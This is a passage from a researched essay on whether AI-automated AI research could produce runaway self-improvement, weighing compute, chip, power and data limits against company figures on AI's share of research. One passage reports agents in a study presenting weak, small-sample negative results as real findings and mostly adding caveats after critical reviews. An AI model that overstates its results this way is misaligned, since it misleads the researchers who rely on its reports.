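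Suppose that labour (*L*) and compute (*E*) both start at 1, and labour increases a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, research effort rises about thirtyfold. If σ is ½, it nearly doubles, and no amount of additional labour would take it above 2. So if σ is below 1, an enormous AI workforce would soon be short of experiments, whatever *r* was in the past.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that period. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by buying much more compute per researcher. Their estimate depended on how they defined compute.

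The baseline model counts the total compute available for experiments. Companies greatly increased compute per researcher as it got cheaper, and the estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, is well above 1. On this view, a large AI workforce could make up for a shortage of chips.

The alternative model counts frontier experiments, which are tests that a company has enough compute to run at close to the scale of its largest models. If a company's compute grows tenfold but so does the compute its largest model needs, the number of frontier experiments stays the same. The estimate of σ is close to zero on this measure, which would mean that labour and experiments are needed in nearly fixed proportions and that extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra compute.

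More efficient software wouldn't remove the obstacle in the frontier-experiments model. It reduces the compute each experiment needs, but companies use the same efficiency gains to train more capable models, and the experiments needed to improve those models grow with them. Chan and colleagues write that, on the available data, an explosion driven by software alone does not appear possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

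The two models therefore use different assumptions about how large an experiment must be to produce useful results, and neither model tests its assumption. Some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. However, researchers have found regular patterns, known as scaling laws, that let them predict a large model's error from a series of much smaller models. Additional AI researchers could look for better methods of extrapolation, which could reduce the need for large experiments.

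Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, consider the results inconclusive. They propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Until someone does either, the estimates of *r* show that full automation could accelerate progress only if experiments do not limit it.

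### Improvements that only work at scale

Another problem is what past efficiency gains consisted of. Researchers usually can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they calculate it as the progress left after accounting for larger training runs. This method assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute whatever the size of the training run. Earlier research put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

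In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested the assumption. They removed well-known innovations from small models one at a time to measure how much each had contributed to efficiency. Together with other innovations from the literature, these accounted for less than a 100-fold improvement. Most of the missing improvement came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the previous design grows with compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

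So part of what looks like progress in software was possible only because hardware was growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with two formulas for capability, where *T* is training compute and a higher *A* means better algorithms. In the usual formula, *A* × *T*, better algorithms always help. In an extreme alternative, min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, they help only while *A* is smaller than *T*. If *T* stays at 10 and *A* rises from 1 to 10, capability rises from 10 to 100 under both formulas. If *A* then rises to 1,000, capability reaches 10,000 under the usual formula but stays at 100 under the extreme one.

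Estimates of *r* from the period of rapid hardware growth are therefore probably too high for a world with fixed hardware, a bias Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the three intervals already include values below 1, so even a moderate correction could reverse the prediction.

Gundlach's result is a serious objection to extrapolating from the past decade, but it does not prove that progress on fixed hardware must stall. Companies that expected to have more compute every year had good reason to look for algorithms that worked well at large scale, and little reason to look for ones that made the most of small training runs. University researchers with few chips do look for algorithms suited to small runs. If hardware stopped growing, AI researchers could do so too, and they might find improvements that nobody has yet had much incentive to seek. Past data cannot show how many such improvements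 exist.

### How long each round takes

Even if ideas and experiments were plentiful, each new system would take time to build. Large training runs now last three months or more. The argument from computer speed assumes that the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the fifth takes only six weeks. If each doubling required a new training run of today's length, the argument would fail by the fifth doubling.

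Real systems improve in steps, but most models of self-improvement treat it as continuous, so that even the smallest gain feeds back at once. Ord proves that progress can reach infinity in finite time only if the time per step shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many steps to fit into a finite period. If every step takes at least some minimum time, however small, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it has no vertical asymptote like the one in Bostrom's model.

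Burtsev argues that the length of a cycle also limits how quickly feedback can build up. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement grows by at most 50% every six months, however much research is done in that time.

Companies can shorten the cycle somewhat by training an existing model further instead of starting again, and by making training more efficient so that models reach a given capability sooner. Ord expects such gains to run into limits, after which progress would settle into faster exponential growth and eventually level off. That would rule out a singularity in the mathematical sense, but change could still be very fast. For example, if AI capability doubled with every three-month training run, a thousandfold increase would take two and a half years.

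## How much of AI research AI systems now do

AI companies published many figures in 2026 on how much their systems contribute to AI research. The figures measure three things: the share of the work that AI does, how much work gets finished, and how fast AI improves. Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's week and an AI system takes over all of it. AI's share of her coding is then 100%, but she can at most double her output, because the rest of her work takes as long as before. If her extra experiments have to wait for the same chips, AI progress speeds up by less than that.

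Outsiders can check few of these figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

### The share of the work

Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, its share was in the low single digits. These figures leave out scripts and experimental code. With those included, Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more. People typed even less of the merged code by hand than the 80% figure suggests, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote and automatic tools produced some of the rest. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for his company in April, though he included code that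 AI had only co-written.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By the end of the study, 17% of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) in these repositories contained traces of AI. This is a minimum, since developers can paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace. Even so, the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI may not describe the field as a whole.

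Code is only part of AI research. In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part in a task. At level 3, it does large parts of it under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement.

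Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the share at 1% in March, so nearly all of the rise happened in five months.

Anthropic had its own models rate these levels from internal records such as Slack messages. This leaves a lot of room for error, since a chat thread seldom shows how closely somebody supervised the work. But a model that misread such threads would probably have inflated February's figure too, so such misreadings can't easily explain a rise from 1% to 26%.

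The index also gives little information about speed. If the work that Claude leads took no human time, and staff spent the hours they saved on the other 74%, they would finish all the work about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The work on which people and AI collaborate might add much more to this speedup, or very little, depending on how long people spend directing and checking it.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation, up from less than one before June. This running time includes time agents spend making no progress, so it measures effort rather than results.

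Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, which requires human direction, but few people would say they could leave such an intern alone for days. High-level planning made up only a very small fraction of what the agents wrote.

The agents seem to have taken over some real work. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

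### How much more gets finished

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more research the extra code might represent.

Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI speeds up nothing else they do. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's output is

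*Y* = *C*^½ × *N*^½,

where *C* is the amount of code and *N* the amount of other work. If *C* rises eightfold and *N* stays the same, output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times.

Kwa finds that the estimate stays within 3% of 2.8 across a broad middle range of assumptions about how easily code can replace other work. At one extreme, if researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they could never have used eight times as much code. Even instant coding would only have doubled their time for everything else, and so doubled the amount of code they could use. At the other extreme, if code replaced other work very easily, they would have moved nearly all their time into coding, and much of the eightfold rise would come from those extra hours.

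A more serious problem is that AI may write more code to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten programmers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as long for the same job, the increase in code after adjusting for that is about 4.4-fold, and the gain in output is around twofold. Researchers also use AI to build things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a chart of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa's final estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

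Anthropic's staff reported a higher gain, with a median estimate of fourfold in a March poll of 130 employees on its research teams. There is good reason to discount that estimate, because programmers in the METR trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those programmers had little practice with the tools, so Anthropic's staff may not be as far off, but the company also expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

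The best measurements of output come from a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per person. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study also had logs of when each developer used AI coding tools.

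The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after she started using AI, and adjusted for how output changed among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already far more productive before they used AI. Suppose a developer goes from ten pull requests a month to fourteen after she starts using AI, while those colleagues go from ten to twelve. Her output has risen by a factor of 1.4 and theirs by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.4/1.2, a gain of about 17%.

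The actual gain was about 12% when a developer started, and it grew with use. It reached 1.5 times under the strictest controls for changes that affected everyone, and twofold only after about nine months. The company as a whole approached its target in April 2026, the tenth month. By then AI had written about 90% of its pull requests, up from almost none, while output had roughly doubled. This is a useful comparison for Anthropic's 80%.

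The doubling reflected, at least partly, a real increase in output. Pull requests got larger, a larger share of them added features or fixed bugs, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. Developers did not undo or repair merged changes more often than before. But each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. *Comprehension Audits* describes a similar pattern in public code, where people review less as signs of automation increase.

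He and colleagues are confident that AI raised output, but not of the exact amount, because nobody assigned the tools at random. They consider the company an unusually favourable case because it put no limit on how much AI its developers used. The company had also told people to increase the quantity it was counting. But the gains were largest in newer code and barely visible in old code, and AI companies have little code from before 2022, so gains at Anthropic could be larger than those in the study. The company's developers were also building customer-support software, not doing AI research.

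### Research without a fixed goal

AI systems already outperform people at some research tasks scored by a fixed measure. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

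Anthropic also gave agents a more open problem: how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they recovered between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

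In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a score to aim for. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own model use, further credits for experiments and full internet access. It couldn't find the answer online because nobody had published it. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

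One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

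The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the authors later found. Over dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text. They had been told what was wrong, so either they couldn't work out a better study or they didn't see that they needed one.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers they were reading and had their own ideas about how to answer the question. The originals also took months, and a good researcher with only six days might not have written a publishable paper either. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent program, nearly all the same failures appeared, so the first program probably did not cause them. The test did not cover the stronger models released since.

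AI systems have had papers accepted, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Kirgis and colleagues describe a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that had one of its three submissions pass peer review at a conference workshop in 2025. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, about half of those accepted would have been rejected on a second attempt.

Anthropic's evidence on research judgment looks more encouraging, but the models did well only where the researcher's choice had room for improvement. Its staff found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, given the session's outcome, then judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos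 Preview's 64%. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A researcher doesn't know in advance which kind of moment she is in, so it's hard to say how much she would gain by following the model's suggestions.

### Whether AI progress has sped up

Anthropic tracks whether AI has doubled the overall pace of its AI progress. In its April system card for Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, the company put the effect "well short of" a sustained doubling and attributed it mostly to engineering rather than research judgment. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

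The evidence for this is limited, and Anthropic hasn't published its method. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on automated research and concluded that a staff survey used in the report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

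The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's June figures on code, along with a lot of sincere belief. But it is harder to suspect marketing when an AI company says its product has not doubled the pace of research.

A gain of less than double is also consistent with researchers who get 2.5 times as much done, because progress depends on computing power as well as people. Kwa cites a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to

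*U*^0.55 × *K*^0.45,

where *U* is the gain in researchers' output and *K* is the growth in compute. With compute unchanged, a 2.8-fold gain for researchers makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. They would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double it. The exponents are one person's estimate, and as with the earlier estimates of how well labour can replace experiments, nobody has measured them directly.

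Kwa warns that the twofold test could therefore miss much of an acceleration. If compute grew eightfold over two years and researchers became 3.5 times as productive, progress would be about five times as fast as before by the time AI's own contribution reached double. In a related criticism, METR says the February report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated all of it. Self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much each further improvement in AI adds to research, not on reaching a doubling, since AI could make research twice as fast and then add nothing more.

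Naam's comparison of OpenAI's research tasks with METR's trend is a more direct reason for doubt. If AI were getting better at research as quickly as it is on METR's test tasks, OpenAI's researchers should have been able to hand it tasks that got much longer every few months.

OpenAI reports that staff delegate more complex tasks than they did in January, which gives some support to the reply that they delegate harder work as models improve. Its September analysis groups tasks by how long they would take a person. This corrects for tasks getting longer, but not for their getting harder in other ways. Within those groups, success rates generally rose between January and July.

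Other features of the analysis support Naam's reading. It can count a task as successful even if someone had to intervene, whereas METR's agents work alone. It also excludes tasks whose outcome was unclear, which are probably common in research. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. Naam's reading is good evidence that METR's trend doesn't apply directly to research inside a company. It is weaker evidence about the pace of AI progress, because a model can speed up a project a great deal by doing many short tasks well.

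Better data would help more than further argument about these charts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report figures such as the share of their research spending that goes to capital, which would rise if computers were replacing staff.

### Lambert's lossy loop

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are now central to building their successors, but doubts that this will lead to runaway improvement. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he says the usual argument for a runaway assumes that models keep producing better models, that each improvement is bigger than the last, and that the process loses no efficiency. He expects friction to break all three assumptions. He predicts that adding agents and compute will increase repetition and waste, so progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential.

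Lambert's prediction can't be tested without specifying a scale for measuring progress. For example, a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index means exponential growth in capability as Cunningham and colleagues define it. Whether progress accelerates also depends on how much friction there is. Suppose that, without friction, each improvement would lead to 1.5 times as much improvement in the next round. If friction wastes a fifth of that, each round still brings 1.2 times as much improvement as the last, so progress accelerates. If it wastes two-fifths, each round brings only 0.9 times as much, so progress fades. Lambert gives reasons to expect such losses but doesn't estimate their size.

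One of his reasons is that AI can automate too narrow a range of research. Agents are good at improving a single number, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. He says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. The data support this well. Claude's 52-fold speed-up had a fixed target, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed when they had to decide what counted as a good answer.

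Lambert also expects little from running ever more agents in parallel. He thinks a researcher gains a lot from three or four, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone can for 300. Similar models tend to produce similar ideas. This fits METR's experiment, in which agents trying to speed up a training program made little progress after the first few thousand dollars had been spent.

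Companies are nevertheless running many agents. Anthropic had about 30,000 at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Agents can start other agents, so the number of tasks a person can think up matters less, but someone still has to judge the results. Reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied were already struggling when the number of pull requests doubled. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck there too. It has automated part of the review, and found that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

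It is also unclear how many discoveries are left for these agents to make. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's remark that an AI company's algorithms become about four times as efficient each year. Ten times as many researchers might raise this to fortyfold if people have overlooked a great deal, but automation might raise it only to eightfold, or to 4.8-fold, if they have already found most of the practical improvements.

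Lambert's last source of friction is the politics of deciding which projects get chips. He doesn't expect companies to hand billions of dollars of computing to AI models. OpenAI made a decision about which projects to support on 7 August, when it restricted work on Astra because early evidence suggested that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to models of that class for one kind of training fell by 59%. Researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, so the restriction mainly changed what they worked on.

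None of this shows whether the loop is losing force with each turn, as Lambert's argument requires. Showing that would require knowing how much each new model added to research. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Growth slowed from 2.3-fold to 1.4-fold, but the last figure covers only about half of its quarter, and a single slowdown in lines of code is weak evidence that the loop is losing force. He and colleagues could not separate the effects of three successive generations of models, so some of the gain they measured may come from developers getting used to the tools.

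Lambert's biggest worry is that automated research will improve the current approach without producing a new one, such as a way to make continual learning work. Anthropic replies that such important ideas come years apart, and that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never acquires good research judgment, the company argues, people could focus on the small share of work that sets the direction and leave the rest to AI. If that share is 5% and can't be sped up, research could become up to twenty times as fast. But the 5% is a guess, and Lambert, who considers intuition and managing complexity central to researchers' work, would put it much higher.

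## Whether chips, power and data can keep pace

AI research needs chips, electricity and training data, no matter how fast it becomes. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that growth slowed, software progress would probably slow too, because some past improvements helped only at larger scale.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much slower growth in compute would delay AI progress. They treat METR's time horizon as the joint result of training compute and algorithms, and assume that investment in compute also improves algorithms. Since horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of compute. If the growth rate of compute halved, the horizon would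 double every eight months instead of every four. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, they estimate that AI systems would manage one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than if the past trend continued.

The model assumes that software alone cannot drive an acceleration, so it isn't evidence for that claim. It estimates how large the effect of a compute shortage would be if better software could not make up for it.

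### Chips

Tim Dettmers, known for his work on running large models with less memory, thinks AI hardware has almost stopped improving. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) begins by observing that computation is physical. A chip has to bring numbers together before it can combine them. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for arithmetic, but they do much less to reduce those needed to move data, which he says grow with the square of the distance. That is why a processor's larger memory caches are slower than its smallest one, even though all use the same technology. The Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz estimated in 2014 that multiplying two 16-bit numbers used about one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), while fetching data from memory outside the chip used more than a thousand.

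Dettmers thinks that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, faster memory stacked beside the processor, and lower-precision number formats. Storing each number in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the data a chip has to move, and going to 8 bits and then 4 halves it twice more. Only two halvings remain before each number is a single bit, and Dettmers's own research suggests that going below 4 bits brings trade-offs instead of clear gains. He expects better ways of connecting chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

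Each further step in AI performance takes exponentially more computation. Exponentially cheaper chips used to roughly offset this. Without them, the cost of each step also grows exponentially, and Dettmers expected scaling to last one or perhaps two more years. He doesn't think superintelligent software would change this. In his view, the transformer is already close to physically optimal, and a cleverer designer could do little to speed up the development, manufacture and testing of new memory.

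Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied within a week that companies use their existing chips inefficiently. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often reach only about 20% of their chips' theoretical peak, and inference (running a trained model) often reaches less than 10%. Together AI sells computing, so it has a commercial interest in the claim, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about its V3 model for anyone to check the training figure.

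DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that comes to

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The run took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 9.6 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds, so each chip averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The chip's peak rate at 8-bit precision, which DeepSeek used for most of the arithmetic, is nearly 2 × 10¹⁵, so utilisation was about 17%.

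At full utilisation, the same chips would have done nearly six times as much work. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that gain covers only about fifteen months of growth. Real programs never reach full utilisation, and a more plausible 50% would cover nine months. Fu is right that there is room for improvement, but in training it looks like another one-time gain of the kind Dettmers describes.

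The low figure for inference also partly supports Dettmers, because it usually results from the time spent moving data. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Nvidia's H100 can do about 300 operations at 16-bit precision in the time it takes to read one byte. Each weight occupies two bytes and needs only two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so serving a single user takes about 0.3% of the chip's computing capacity. Serving 30 users at once raises that to about 10%, because each weight read is used for 30 tokens. Reiner Pope, who runs a chip start-up, adds that the time needed to read the weights sets a minimum delay for every token, and that memory is "not getting hugely better".

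Connecting more chips helps because each one then reads only a share of the weights. Nvidia's H100 systems typically linked eight GPUs closely, while its newer racks link 72. In tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, one such rack, the GB200, performed up to 55 times as well as H100s when each user received 75 tokens a second. The later GB300 reached up to 65 times the H100's performance at the same 8-bit precision. These are best cases, and Dettmers made an exception for rack-level improvements. Even so, "GPUs no longer improve" poorly describes gains this large for the people who pay to run models.

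Further gains of this size depend partly on whether small improvements multiply. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel claims that designing models, chips and low-level software together can turn successive twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would take between six and seven doublings, with no loss of value from one to the next. Slides from SPCL (2025), a computing laboratory at ETH Zurich, set a higher target, a thousandfold reduction in cost. Dettmers would object that ideas in the same area overlap, so using one reduces the gain from the next. Neither side has shown how much the remaining ideas overlap.

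Easy savings in training models might still be available because companies can have good reason to put speed ahead of efficiency. Trask explains in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* that a company racing its rivals may sensibly spend $100 million to train a model in three months rather than $10 million to train it in eight. If chips became scarce, companies would have more reason to look for such savings.

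Physics limits how energy-efficient chips can become, but that limit is some way off. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. Practical transistors and wires need far more. In 2023 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that conventional chips could eventually become about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were then. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, that would take about sixteen years. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* predicts that software, chip technology and chip production will all level off eventually, though progress could slow long before then.

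Dettmers and Fu disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Dettmers counts physical work as part of AGI, so the AGI his title rules out is more demanding than human-level AI as defined here. He is also an enthusiastic user of AI, and says that a model produced more than 95% of the essay's text from his dictation. In a January 2026 podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, both men said AI agents were already very useful to people who know how to direct them. The episode also named designs beyond the classic transformer as something to watch that year, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the transformer is nearly optimal. Dettmers's observation that small Chinese companies come close to the best models with far fewer resources is also hard to reconcile with that claim. If they can do that, better software can replace a good deal of hardware.

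His argument about cost is stronger than his claim that GPUs have stopped improving. Epoch AI has estimated that hardware of a given performance gets about 30% cheaper each year. For training compute to grow fourfold a year, spending would still have to grow about 2.8-fold. A company that spent $10 billion this year would have to spend $1.7 trillion five years from now. No company can keep that up, so growth in compute will have to slow, though it need not stop, even if chips go on improving at their usual rate. Better use of existing chips could delay the slowdown by a year or more.

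### Power and memory

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the site could power 47 million brains. A brain uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours in its first eighteen years, which Colossus 2 would use in twelve seconds at full capacity.

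The comparison is uneven because a data centre may train several models and serve millions of people, while a brain supports one mind. The energy used to train a model can also be spread over any number of copies. The 946 megawatts include cooling and other equipment, but the 20 watts leave out the body that keeps the brain alive.

It would be fairer to compare the energy a brain and a GPU use to do the same work. Suppose that a GPU and its share of the building's overhead draw 2,000 watts and serve 50 users at 75 tokens a second each, which is 40 watts per user. Chan and colleagues estimate 500,000 tokens for a researcher's working day. Generating them at that speed would take just under two hours and use about 75 watt-hours, while a brain uses 160 watt-hours in an eight-hour day. The 2,000 watts and 50 users are only illustrative, and the comparison assumes that the tokens are as good as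 the researcher's work, which is often false. But brains are not obviously millions of times more efficient at jobs that software can do.

Dettmers puts more weight on the brain's efficiency. In a forum comment posted as tim_dettmers, he says that the brain's computing density is many orders of magnitude beyond any classical computer we will ever be able to design. Silicon packed that tightly would overheat, and nobody could manufacture it. This is a good argument against building a human-level computer the size of a brain, but a much weaker one against human-level AI, because a data centre can spread its chips over as much land as it needs.

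In his essay, Dettmers also argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support a larger brain as well as her own. He thinks computers are close to a similar limit. A data centre's consumption has no such biological limit, but it does depend on how much electricity people can generate and deliver to it.

If each year training compute grew fourfold and chips became 40% more efficient, the power needed would nearly triple annually. A single site using 946 megawatts would need about 63 gigawatts after four years, roughly an eighth of average electricity use in the United States. Splitting the work among several sites would help with local shortages but would not reduce the total.

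Grids were already struggling to supply much smaller amounts of power. In December 2025, PJM, which operates the largest US grid, held an auction for generating capacity in 2027–28. Even at the highest price the rules allowed, the auction ended 6.6 gigawatts short of the reliability target, a gap about seven times the capacity of Colossus 2. A month earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said the company might have chips sitting in stock because it lacked powered buildings to plug them into.

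Companies can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site, as xAI did with gas turbines at its first Memphis data centre. This costs more, and buyers of large turbines were facing waits of several years by late 2025. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand with existing capacity if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, mostly at peak times. AI training is a reasonable candidate for such cuts, since a training program can save its progress and pause.

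Memory chips are a separate constraint. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Micron says that this memory takes about three times as much silicon wafer as the same amount of ordinary memory. In December 2025 the company said it could meet only half to two-thirds of demand from some important customers, and it expected the shortage to last beyond 2026. New factories take years to build and equip.

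Chan and colleagues focus on software partly because companies can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while better hardware usually has to wait for manufacturing and construction. A large automated workforce might design an excellent memory chip in a week and still wait three years for a factory. So far the shortages have mostly raised prices and caused delays, because companies that pay enough still get their power and memory. If demand for power kept tripling, construction could not keep up, and AI progress that relied on new hardware would slow. AI could still improve itself on the chips companies already have, if software alone can sustain it.

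### Data

More chips are of limited use for training without new data. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that after 2028, people will probably not be adding text to the internet fast enough to sustain even today's pace of AI progress. The estimate comes from Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, who in 2024 put the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

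A rough calculation gives a similar date. Research on scaling suggests that the best use of four times the compute is a model twice as large, trained on twice as much text. Llama 3 used about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If compute grows fourfold a year, the amount of text doubles each year, and training sets reach 300 trillion tokens after 4.3 years, in 2028.

Developers can stretch the supply. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as having new text, which would add another two doublings. Images and video would add more. The sceptic in *Will scaling work*, an essay written as a debate, replies that these are one-off gains and can't keep up with a requirement that grows exponentially. That is correct, but better algorithms may also reduce the requirement. Cunningham and colleagues cite work suggesting that most algorithmic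 progress has the same effect as enlarging the data set, in which case data need not become a bottleneck. They also cite several researchers who expect that it could. Children learn language from far fewer words, which suggests there is room for improvement but doesn't show how to achieve it.

Developers can also have models produce their own training data. In mathematics, a developer gives the model a problem with a known answer and has it write, say, 16 solutions. A program compares each final answer with the right one. Training then makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely and the rest less likely, and the process repeats with new problems. Nobody has to write worked solutions for the model to learn from. DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero in 2025, and the model's average score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over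 70%.

The method requires the model to succeed occasionally. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it has only a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so it usually learns nothing. Developers can start with easier problems or run more attempts. Either way, they are replacing text with computation, which partly relieves the data shortage but increases demand for chips and power.

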